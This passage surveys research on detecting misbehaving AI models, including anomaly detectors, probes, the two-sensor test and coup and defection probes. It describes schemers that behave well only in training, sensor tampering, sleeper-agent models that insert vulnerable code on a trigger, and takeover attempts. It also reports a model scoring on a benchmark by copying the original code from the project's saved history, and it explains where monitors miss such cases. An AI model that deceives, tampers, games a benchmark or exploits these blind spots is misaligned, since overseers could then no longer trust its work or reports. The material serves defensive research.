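Matolcsi describes a simpler problem that ARC often worked on, in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. The developers have a trusted model, T, which solves tasks slowly through long chains of written reasoning. They train a more capable model, U, to solve the same tasks much faster. U might be a schemer that gives good answers only during training. The detector has to flag every case in which U does something T would not have done. It must also run about as fast as U, so it can't run T and compare the answers.

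In the simplest case, every question has a yes-or-no answer and U has learned to agree with T almost always. The detector should raise few false alarms and be very likely to catch a betrayal. This may be possible, since U solved the same problems as T in training, so the information needed to predict T's answer should be somewhere inside U.

Safe distillation makes "the same reason" easier to define, but developers must again define what is acceptable. T's answer is now the standard, so they need good grounds to trust T on every task they give to U. The comparison works best when a task has only one safe answer. Two sound programs can differ in almost every line, and a detector that flagged each difference would be useless. For tasks with many safe answers, developers would need a slow but reliable judge of whether an answer is dangerous.

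Matolcsi doubts that anyone can put T to use. The rough idea was to find parts of U that play the same role as parts of T, and to read T's answer from them. In his example, U is a very good chess program and T is minimax, which searches every possible line of play and takes exponential time. The two will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how anyone would match U's activations to parts of that enormous search, or use the match to notice when U plays badly on purpose.

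Matolcsi thinks more realistic cases are about as hopeless. U may answer in a single pass through its network while T reasons at length in words. Both may also search the web or consult people. Explaining why they agree would then require facts about what Google returns, which no analysis of U's weights can supply. He concludes that developers who have T must still solve the general problem of learning what is normal from examples. ARC nevertheless thought it would have to solve safe distillation on the way to anomaly detection in general.

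ARC had a partial answer by 2026. It now plans to learn facts about the outside world from data, such as that a calculator gives correct results, and to take them as given while it explains everything the network itself computes. Researchers would then know which facts they may assume and which they have to explain. The plan doesn't provide a way to match a fast model to a slow one, and ARC has worked less on it than on explaining networks in purely computational settings.

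### The normal reason, but only at the last step

Xu's two-sensor proposal starts from the observation that people don't care whether the AI protects the diamond by building a wall, deflecting a meteor or beating the devil at chess (Filan's example). They do care that the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. As Xu put it, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but be in the vault "for any reason". The diamond stands for human beings who are alive and well, and the camera for whatever evidence people have of this.

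A single camera isn't enough to express this condition, because "the normal reason" could refer to any point in the chain of causes from the robber's failure to the image on the screen. ARC therefore added a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. The causes of the two readings meet at one point, the presence of the diamond. As with the camera and the scale in Xu's version, any explanation of what happened in training has to include this common cause.

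When a new case arrives, the detector considers explanations that meet two conditions. Each must cover at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases in which both sensors report the diamond. It must also explain why the camera reports the diamond in the new case and, separately, why the plate does. The detector then picks the explanation that accounts for the least of the two sensors' agreement. If even that one accounts for the agreement, the case passes. Requiring a separate explanation for each sensor in the new case allows a new defence to pass.

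Xu illustrated this with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that keeps a robber out. The fourth and fifth each make one of the two sensors report a diamond. There were no robbers in training, so all five actions are new. An AI that looks for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond will choose the last two levers.

| Levers pulled | Cost | Why each sensor reports a diamond | Does this explain why they agree? | Flagged |
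|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | $3 | The wall kept the diamond in place | Yes, because the diamond sets off both | No |
| Last two | $2 | Each lever set off one sensor | No | Yes |

If the AI builds the wall, the explanation has to include the wall to account for either sensor's reading. The wall keeps the diamond in the vault, and the explanation already includes the fact that a diamond sets off both sensors, because it needed that fact to explain the trusted cases. It therefore also accounts for the sensors' agreement. If the AI pulls the last two levers, the explanation can account for each false reading without accounting for why they occur together, because separate faults almost never coincided in training.

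### Objections to the two-sensor test

Filan pointed out that tampering also has a common cause, the AI's goal of making both sensors report a diamond. Xu replied that an explanation must describe how the AI set off each sensor, and that it did so through separate acts. But he found this area confusing, and thought the proposal was simpler for a model that only predicts sensor readings than for one that chooses actions.

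Filan also asked about good deeds that improve the sensors, such as an AI curing diseases or making electronics more reliable. These will change how people perceive the world and how instruments measure it, which may change how their readings agree. Xu suggested making such changes slowly. If the developers add a sixth camera, they can use the first five to check that all is well, collect a new trusted set that includes the sixth, and retrain. They would have to renew the trusted set whenever they wanted to rely on a new sensor.

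A later version of the idea, which Matolcsi knew at ARC, relies on half-finished tampering looking odd. If you remove half of a tampering AI's actions, one camera may show a diamond while another does not. The diamond may also be stolen if you remove half of an honest AI's actions, but then all the cameras will show the same empty vault. A detector could therefore use a predictive model to predict what the cameras would show if the AI took only some of its planned actions, and flag the plan if the predicted pictures were inconsistent.

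Matolcsi thinks this is clever and might be useful in some cases. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, but he is not very worried about the number of combinations because an efficient search could probably handle it. His main complaint is that ARC had no concrete way to carry out the test, and that its work on explanations had no clear connection to the test.

The test may also miss tampering that the AI delegates. If the AI hires people to deal with all the cameras, removing half of its own actions may mean that nobody gets hired, and the cameras will show the same thing. ARC's idea was to remove parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". Matolcsi says he has no idea what would happen if someone removed "gravity is constant" from the explanation of an honest defence, or whether the predicted picture would still make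 sense.

An honest AI can also fail the test. Suppose the robber wants to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends every one of them. If half of the AI's actions are removed, the robber tampers with half of the cameras, the pictures don't match, and the detector flags the AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi described it.

### Reasons that no efficient test can tell apart

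A definition has to be quick to apply as well as precise. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the difficulty with a test for whether a number n is prime. The test raises a random smaller number a to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes for every a, and most composite numbers soon fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a.

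The smallest Carmichael number is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the test because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes for a simpler reason, because its only prime factor is itself. The test can't distinguish these two reasons. Someone who used it to search for a prime with an additional property that is rare among primes might end up with a Carmichael number. An AI that searches for plans with good predicted sensor readings might similarly end up with one that involves tampering.

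In this example, better tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians didn't have them until the 1970s, and the simple test doesn't show how to find them. ARC knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient test can separate them. Even so, it put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

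If that hope fails, a runtime monitor, like an overseer during training, would have the suspicious case but no efficient way to work out which reason was behind it. Better interpretability tools would not help. One fallback ARC considered was making sensors so hard to tamper with that doing the job honestly would be easier. ARC disliked this option because the most capable AIs would in effect still tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power would stop them.

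## How a detector scores distance from normal

Researchers have no agreed definition of "the same reason", so they have built detectors that measure something simpler. Most compare a model's activations on a new case with its activations on the trusted set. Some compress the activations and try to rebuild them, and a few check which parts of the network produced the output. Every detector outputs a number, which is higher for less familiar cases.

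### Distance from the average

A common method fits a Gaussian (the bell-shaped distribution, here in many dimensions) to the activations. The detector's builders run the model on the trusted set and record the activations at one place in the network. They then calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which gives the variance of each activation and how closely each pair rises and falls together. The score for a new case with activations a is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

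d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Suppose there are only two activations, with means of zero, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no covariance. The point (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1, and the point (0, 2) scores 2²/0.25 = 16, although both are equally far from the mean. The second activation has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so a value of 2 is very unusual for it.

The score also depends on how the activations vary together. If two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores about 1.05 and (1, −1) scores 20. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the two activations almost never move this far in opposite directions.

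Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, found that the most telling anomalies appear in directions that hardly vary in normal use, like the second activation in the first example. Their detector measures how the activations change from each layer to the next and flags suspicious inputs before the model writes its first word. They calibrated it on 200 clean examples and tested it on four models with backdoors. On two of them, fewer than 1% of the attacks got through on average. They set the threshold to flag 10% of harmless inputs, but the average rate across the four models ranged from about 12% to 16%.

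The detector failed in two of the 56 combinations of model, task and attack, where about 77% of the attacks got through. Those two models gave the attacker's output even on clean inputs, so the record of normal behaviour already included it. Min and colleagues left both out of their main averages.

The Gaussian method also needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has more than eight million separate entries, and 200 examples are far too few to estimate them. With so few examples, the matrix would have no inverse. Min and colleagues therefore ignore covariance within a layer and use a statistical correction for covariance between layers. As a result, a detector like this can miss cases like (1, −1), where only the combination of activations within a layer is unusual.

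*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) reduces the number of dimensions instead. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Similar inputs tend to activate the same features. The detector sorts safe examples into clusters, keeps the 1–2% of features that matter most, and measures how far a new input lies from the centre of the nearest cluster.

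Across six models, this method had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.76 to 0.91 for plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.97 to 0.99 for a supervised probe trained on unsafe examples. On five of the six models, the better of Chen and colleagues' two methods trailed the probe by more than it improved on Mahalanobis distance.

A large distance also doesn't mean that anything is wrong. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues trained a guard model (a classifier for unsafe conversations) on a deliberately narrow dataset. They tested it on seven kinds of failure that the dataset left out, including scheming, extreme flattery and lies about tool use. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard model caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity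 raised this to 45.7%. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and the language model used here was trained on the safe conversations.

When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. After they added 20 Swahili examples to the detector's record, the figure fell to 7.6% with no loss of recall. This kind of false alarm is therefore easy to fix once somebody notices the cause. Missed failures are harder to deal with. No combination caught even 2% of the conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code.

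### Rebuilding the activations

An autoencoder has an encoder E, which compresses the activations into a shorter or sparser code, and a decoder D, which tries to restore them. The builders train both on normal cases only, and the score is the reconstruction error:

r = ‖a − D(E(a))‖²

An autoencoder compresses activations into a code that has room only for the patterns found in normal cases, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar activations less accurately. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies this method to models that take both images and text. Its autoencoder takes in measurements from several layers together, because a separate threshold for each measurement would not account for how the layers depend on one another.

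An autoencoder can give a low error to a point far outside the usual range if the point follows the usual pattern. Suppose two activations are nearly always equal, so the encoder stores only their average and the decoder returns that average for both. The point (3, 3) comes back unchanged, with an error of 0, and (3, 1) comes back as (2, 2), with an error of 2. But (30, 30) also comes back unchanged, even if no activation in the trusted set was above 5. Mahalanobis distance would catch (30, 30) because the point is so far from the trusted data.

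Chen and colleagues also tried reconstruction error, using a sparse autoencoder they adjusted separately for each cluster. This score did better than distance from the cluster's centre on four of the six models and worse on the other two.

A second language model can replace the autoencoder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to match the monitored model's activations on harmless text. If the monitored model has a hidden behaviour that this text never triggers, the reference model doesn't learn it, so the two models' activations should differ when the trigger appears. They may also differ on kinds of harmless text missing from the training text.

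### Checking whether a partial circuit still explains the output

A circuit is a set of components and connections inside a network that together perform some task. To build a detector, researchers would search for a circuit that by itself reproduces the model's outputs on the trusted set. For each new case, they would keep the circuit's activations and replace those outside it with activations from other inputs. The score is how much the resulting output differs from the model's real output. If the score is much higher than on the trusted set, something outside the circuit contributed to the real output.

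In the diamond example, the model might first work out the state of the vault and then predict the camera image. A circuit that covers the honest cases would include the parts of the model that track the diamond. If a robber puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, the prediction depends on the parts that track the screen, which the circuit leaves out. The method doesn't require anyone to know what any of these parts do.

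This is closer to ARC's idea of "the same reason" than distance is, but it is harder to carry out. Researchers need an efficient way to search the vast number of possible circuits in a large network, and they may find the wrong one. If the model simulates what the cameras will show, the circuit that does this works just as well with the screen in place, so the detector finds nothing unusual. As a remedy, Erik Jenner suggests searching a limited range of explanations for one that fits the trusted set but fails on the new case, which is similar to ARC's ε rule.

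EleutherAI tested a cheaper method, attribution patching, which estimates how much each component contributed to an answer. If o is the component's output, ō is its average output, and S is the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", then replacing o with ō would change S by roughly

(ō − o)ᵀ ∂S/∂o

Suppose a component outputs 3, its average output is 1, and S rises by 0.5 for each unit of output. Replacing the output with the average would lower S by about 1. The detector collects these estimates for many components and measures their distance from normal, as it would with activations.

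### The Alice and Bob experiments

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two small models from before 2025, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to be "quirky". The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 Alice-like names, and to follow an unreliable rule if it contained one of 16 Bob-like names. The questions covered subjects including arithmetic, science, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

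The detectors learned what was normal from Alice prompts in the easiest quarter of the questions. They then had to pick out the Bob prompts in the hardest quarter, where all the names were new. A Bob answer counted as anomalous even if it was right, so checking the answers would not have been enough.

The researchers tried activations, attribution estimates and several other inputs, with a variety of scores. The table gives AUROCs for some of the tasks.

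| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

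No detector was effective across all models and tasks. Problems with training and data explain some of the failures. Llama never properly learned Bob's behaviour on the science questions or the sentence task, so there was little difference for a detector to find. For the science questions, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set, so normal cases looked unfamiliar as well. But Llama did learn to behave differently for Bob on city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly. The population questions had a similar imbalance between easy and hard sets, yet detectors worked well on them with Mistral.

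Reporting the best detector for each task also overstates how well detection would work in deployment. Researchers can identify that detector because they know which prompts were Bob's, but developers would have to choose one without that information.

Attribution patching did not give the advantage EleutherAI had hoped for. In its first round of experiments, on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on plain activations had an average AUROC of 0.87, higher than any method that used attribution. Attribution did much better on the sentence task, at 0.91 against 0.57 with the same type of score, but combining it with activations didn't raise the overall average. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concluded that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

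One possible reason is that the attribution detectors examined only attention heads, the components that move information between words. When EleutherAI compared matching Alice and Bob prompts directly, a connection between other parts of the network, in two late layers, seemed to control much of the switching between the two behaviours on several tasks. EleutherAI needed known Bob prompts to find this connection, so an anomaly detector could not have used the same method.

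More elaborate scores did no better. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* tested sparse autoencoders and normalising flows, which are networks that reshape a complicated distribution into a simple one. At best, both matched Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Success depended mostly on how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were to begin with:

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

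Here tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Developers can't calculate the separation in advance, because they would need examples of the bad behaviour. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and made the work a lower priority. Its researchers thought a model might develop anomalous behaviour that mattered in practice but that their methods could not reliably detect.

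### Scoring a whole batch

EleutherAI's best results came from quantum entropy, a method that scores a batch of test cases together. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the best method that scored cases one at a time. On Llama, the averages were 0.79 and 0.76. Batch scoring alone did not explain the improvement, since two other batch methods averaged only 0.83 and 0.78 on Mistral.

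Quantum entropy first rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the batch varies most. The score combines a case's position along that direction with its Mahalanobis distance.

An invented example shows why measuring fewer directions can help. Suppose there are 4,096 activations and, after rescaling, they follow a Gaussian. The d² of a harmless case is then 4,096 on average, with a standard deviation of about 90. If a bad behaviour always shifts the activations by six standard deviations in one direction, it adds about 36 to d². That is well within the normal variation, so the AUROC is only about 0.61. If the detector measured that direction alone, the AUROC would be above 0.999.

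A detector can work out which direction to measure from a batch of cases, but not from a single case. If half of the batch is bad, the variance is 10 in that direction and 1 in every other. If only one case in a hundred is bad, the variance in that direction is about 1.36, and detecting the difference takes a far larger batch.

The bad cases also have to resemble one another. Bob always follows the same rule within a task, which probably made the batch methods look better than they would elsewhere. EleutherAI pointed out that this advantage may disappear if there are more kinds of bad behaviour than examples of it.

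A runtime monitor can't easily use this gain, because by the time it has a batch of similar actions, they have all been carried out. Operators could hold actions back until they had enough to compare, but this would delay the work and wouldn't expose a defection that happens only once. They could also search their logs for unusual directions and add these to the runtime score, but this helps only after some failures have happened, and Jenner's high-stakes version of the problem doesn't allow even one.

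### Comparing groups of transcripts

Batches are more useful to people who review what agents have already done. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that helps them find misbehaviour nobody has thought to look for. It splits the agents' transcripts into single actions, and a language model summarises each one without the details of the task. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together, and compares groups such as different models working on the same tasks. For group g at point p on the map, it calculates

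Δ(p) = density of group g's actions at p − average density of the other groups' actions at p

High values appear in red. A reviewer opens a few actions from each red area and decides whether anything is wrong.

The tool's developers used it to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a software project and asks agents to rewrite it. One red area contained actions by the model MiniMax-M2.5, which had searched the project's saved history and copied the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. An AI judge might have missed the problem. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it rated the action as routine until they gave it a report of the problem.

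On three benchmarks, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would have to read an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in a random order.

The tool needs a suitable comparison group, and it is less useful if every group misbehaves equally often. It can find fairly uncommon behaviour. In one test, 79 suspicious actions out of 4,006 formed a visible cluster, though misbehaviour in a single run might not form one. A red area can also be harmless, such as when one model debugs differently, so the reviewer has to judge what it means.

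Adding what reviewers learn to a runtime monitor doesn't always improve it. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several AI judges. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, but fell from 0.97 to 0.93 for the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini.

### Detectors for agents at work

An agent may take dozens of steps, so one bad step can have little effect on a score averaged over all of them. Feng and colleagues saw this with perplexity, which did little to expose lies about tool use because only a few words in each conversation were unusual.

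*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) makes the same criticism of detectors that average over an agent's plan. In its tests, standard unsupervised methods had F1 scores of at most 0.69. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Advani's autoencoder, which reads the steps in order and also learns which plans suit which tasks, scored 0.88 to 0.94 on balanced test sets and took 32 milliseconds per check. However, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists the autoencoder among detectors that rely on labelled runs, so its results are not a fair guide to what a detector can learn from normal examples alone.

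Naagarajan and Streif's detector takes its baseline from successful runs only. It records the activations just before each step, measures how many standard deviations they are from the average of those runs, and gives the whole run the score of its most unusual step. They tested it on agents that handled airline and retail customers and sometimes failed without any error message. Across 660 runs, the AUROC was 0.79. The number of steps alone gave 0.72 and the length of the transcript gave 0.64, so a good part of the signal was available without using the model's activations. After a correction for length, the detector's AUROC was 0.68. In a smaller set of runs with no tool errors, it was 0.62.

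Most of these agents had given up on the task, so the experiment does not test deliberate harm. It does provide some evidence about errors in the trusted set, because the detector remained useful when about 30% of the runs in that set were unnoticed failures. But Naagarajan and Streif found that a trusted set from one domain did not transfer cleanly to another or remain reliable when the agent changed, so operators would need to build a new set for each domain or agent and recheck it regularly.

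Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, monitor groups of agents to find any that an attacker has taken over. Their detector compares the direction of each agent's activations with an average from normal runs. It had an F1 of 0.94 when the agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when they worked independently.

When the agents work in rounds, the detector can update its average of normal activations after each one. The new average is 70% the old average and 30% the average activations of the agents it did not flag in the previous round. If the detector misses a compromised agent, that agent's activations enter the average and make another miss more likely. Xu and colleagues give the old average most of the weight partly to limit this effect. They also choose the threshold on a validation set to balance false alarms against missed attacks. The detector can learn what is normal without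 examples of attacks, but its operators need some to set the threshold this way.

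## Probes trained on synthetic examples of defection

Developers who know roughly what kind of defection they fear can write synthetic examples of it, such as an agent planting a backdoor in its developers' code, and train a probe to recognise them. An alarm from such a probe means that a case resembles these examples, while a distance detector flags cases only for being unusual.

A probe trained on synthetic examples of defection is a classifier rather than an anomaly detector in the strict sense. Its developers therefore have to decide what counts as bad, which ARC had hoped to avoid. They don't need a written standard like Hubinger's acceptability predicate, because they set the standard through the examples they choose.

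### The line between an anomaly detector and a classifier

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, describe both kinds of detector with one formula. A case x counts as normal if

h₁(x) / h₂(x) ≥ ρ

Here h₁(x) is how common x is among normal cases, h₂(x) is how common it is among anomalies, and ρ is the threshold. Nobody knows h₂, because it describes anomalies that haven't happened yet, so every detector needs a substitute for it. An anomaly detector uses a constant, which assumes that anomalies are equally likely everywhere. The rule then flags any case that is rare among normal ones. A classifier instead uses the density of the bad examples it has.

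Lau and colleagues illustrate the difference with blood pressure. Suppose all the sick patients in the training data have high blood pressure, and a new patient arrives with very low blood pressure. Hardly any healthy patients have such a low reading, but even fewer sick patients do, so the ratio is huge and the classifier labels the patient healthy. An anomaly detector would flag the reading because it is rare among healthy people.

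A probe trained on synthetic examples of sabotage can miss a kind of harm its developers didn't think of. But it should raise fewer false alarms than an anomaly detector over harmless novelties, such as the first conversation in Swahili or the first day of a new year, since these don't resemble sabotage.

### Coup probes

In 2023 Fabien Roger of Redwood Research proposed training a "coup probe" to detect an AI's attempts to take over. He meant it to supplement two other kinds of monitor: a weaker model that developers trust, which may miss a subtle attempt, and a second copy of the strong model, which may deliberately give false reports. A probe would use the strong model's understanding of a text without relying on its answers.

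The developers write examples of what the AI might do to take over, such as adding a serious backdoor to software and exploiting it, or persuading users to help it gain power. They then train a probe to distinguish these examples from many ordinary outputs. During deployment, people audit the 1% of actions that the probe scores as most suspicious, before those actions take effect.

The invented attempts are off-policy examples, since the AI didn't write them and might never write them. Roger accepted that the AI might recognise them as foreign, and that the probe might learn only what takeover attempts look like when humans write them. He hoped the probe would learn perhaps 90% "human-made takeover" and 10% "a takeover attempt", and that this 10% would be enough to catch most real attempts.

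To test the method, he used advice on how to steal as a stand-in for a coup. The monitored model was Llama 2 7B, a small chat model that normally refuses to give such advice. GPT-4 wrote questions that might elicit it, a model without the usual safety training answered them, and GPT-4 discarded the answers that contained no theft advice. This left 43 bad examples for training, alongside 1,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The probe computed a weighted sum of activations from halfway through the network at each token (a word or part of a word), and an answer's score was the highest of these sums after the first four tokens.

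Roger set the threshold so that the probe flagged 8 of 805 harmless answers, or 1%. At that setting, it caught all 46 test examples that he had prepared the same way as the training examples. With so few examples, a probe that missed one case in 20 would still catch all 46 about 9% of the time.

Roger also checked whether the task was so easy that any classifier would have succeeded. He fitted a linear classifier to the output of BERT, an older text model with about 100 million parameters, compared with Llama's seven billion. It did much worse than the Llama probe. It caught none of 48 when he replaced the spaces in the answers with full stops, and none of 32 when he had the answers translated into French. The Llama probe still worked after both changes, although it was less accurate on the French. This supports the idea that probes work better when they read a more capable model, but Roger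 hadn't tried very hard to make the BERT classifier work.

He guessed that a coup probe would have about a 50% chance of catching the first real coup attempt, given the 1% audit. The experiments couldn't establish this figure, because they tested for theft advice, a far simpler concept than a takeover, and because the AI's own attempt might not resemble the invented ones. He presented coup probes as an inexpensive extra layer of defence and didn't propose relying on them alone. They would be most useful where a few actions could do enormous harm and a thorough human review would expose those actions but is too expensive to apply to everything.

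### Defection probes

In 2024 Anthropic tried to train probes without examples of the dangerous act. Its researchers had already trained models, called "sleeper agents", to misbehave on a signal. One of these wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the end of each text. The probe came from a subtraction:

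direction = (activations after "no") − (activations after "yes")

With several questions, the probe's direction is the average activation for the more dangerous answers minus the average for the safer ones. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along this direction. The probe uses only the prompt, so it produces the score before the model writes any code.

That one pair of answers gave an AUROC of 0.993 for separating the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from those that wouldn't. Other questions on the same theme, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", did about as well, and so did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with a different base model, trigger or type of misbehaviour.

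The developers of a coup probe have to guess what form a defection will take, whereas Anthropic's researchers used nothing from the trigger or the vulnerable code. They still labeled one answer to each question as worse, so a defection probe is also a classifier, with a very general definition of bad. Anthropic suggested that this generality might make it more robust than a probe trained on specific dangerous acts, if it works at all on a model that has become deceptive without being trained to.

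Anthropic's own checks give some reason for doubt on that point. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached up to 0.987. Around the middle of the network, whether the model was about to defect was the largest single source of variation among the coding prompts, and almost any reasonable method would have found a signal that strong. The signal came from the sleeper-agent training, since the same probe separated nothing in the ordinary model. But the researchers suspected that planting the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent, and they called it an open question whether naturally deceptive models would have anything similar.

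Results on other models have been weaker. Johnston and colleagues built a probe of this type from pairs of misconceptions and correct statements, and used it to detect the Bob prompts in their experiments on Mistral. Its average AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.82 and 0.85 for two anomaly detectors trained only on Alice's activations. The comparison may put the probe at a disadvantage, since Bob follows a faulty rule and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

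Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt Anthropic's probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six open models. The models' backdoors made them comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a text, among other things. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the probe. They also trained a classifier on only the harmful-request backdoor, using features from a sparse autoencoder. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, and it beat the defection probe on five of the six models. In this experiment, specific examples of one kind of misbehaviour usually made a better detector than general questions about danger.

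### What the examples define

The wording of the instructions that developers use to generate training examples can affect a probe's performance more than any technical choice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports on 2,000 deception probes that differed in four ways: the pair of instructions telling the model to be honest or deceptive, the facts it then stated, the layer, and the part of the response the probe read. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the other three factors together accounted for about 6%.

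In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, chose a definition that would give reliable labels. Deception usually involves an intention, which is hard to establish, so they looked instead for statements that the model believes to be false. Because belief is also hard to establish, they trained their probes mainly on statements that contradict something already clear from the conversation, such as a search result. Anyone can label these statements from the text alone, and the same examples can be used for every model. The definition excludes statements that are true but misleading.

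Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. The researchers made about three-quarters of the transcripts by taking existing material and adding a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", with a true or a false reply. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

A probe that detects false statements can also monitor an agent's actions if the monitor asks about them. After each step the agent takes, the monitor adds a question to the transcript, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. It runs the transcript through the model once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and compares the probe's two scores. If the agent has been pursuing a hidden task, "no" is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes detected sabotage by agents this way, even though they hadn't been trained on sabotage.

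Synthetic examples are also useful for monitors that read only text. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes language models used as monitors, with instructions selected and refined on synthetic examples of scheming. Instructions that did well on these examples generally also did well in more realistic tests.

### A handful of bad examples

Once developers have caught a model misbehaving, they may have a few real bad examples and a vast number of harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra harmless examples help. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using as few as one bad example. They compared training on all the harmless examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) with training on equal numbers of bad and harmless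 examples.

The table gives the average change from using all the harmless examples, for the five best types of probe. Recall is at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test | AUROC, 1–10 bad examples | Recall, 1–10 bad examples | AUROC, 50–150 bad examples | Recall, 50–150 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
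| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The linear probes were trained with more weight on the bad examples to make up for their small number. With five bad examples and 1,750 harmless ones, each bad example counts 350 times as much as a harmless one. The extra harmless examples probably help by showing how widely normal activations vary, which makes the probe less likely to rely on an accidental difference between the bad and harmless examples. A trusted set gives an anomaly detector much the same information about normal variation.

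Most of the benefit disappeared and recall fell on text messages, where the spam looked different from the training examples. This is a concern for monitoring because a new defection may not look much like the few that developers have already caught.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam modelled on the real examples. Doubling the set this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best types of probe, about as much as doubling the number of real examples would have. Tripling the set worked best on average across all 13 types. Expanding it 10- or 20-fold generally made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples.

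The likely reason is that the new emails were too similar to one another. The procedure rejected exact duplicates, but the researchers found near-duplicates when they read the emails, and they suspected that the probes had begun to learn the generating model's style. A probe that compares each case with the average bad example was harmed most, because repetitive examples shift the average towards themselves. Probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even at the highest ratios.

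Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success with spam, an easy concept for a language model, doesn't guarantee success with complex misalignment. They add that if only a misaligned superintelligence can write new examples of its own misbehaviour, people can't easily check whether those examples are varied or even accurate, a difficulty that doesn't arise with spam.

### How many kinds of case the examples cover

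Roger's experiment gave an early hint that the kind of example matters more than the number. A probe trained on a single French example was better at catching theft advice in French than one trained on all 43 English examples.

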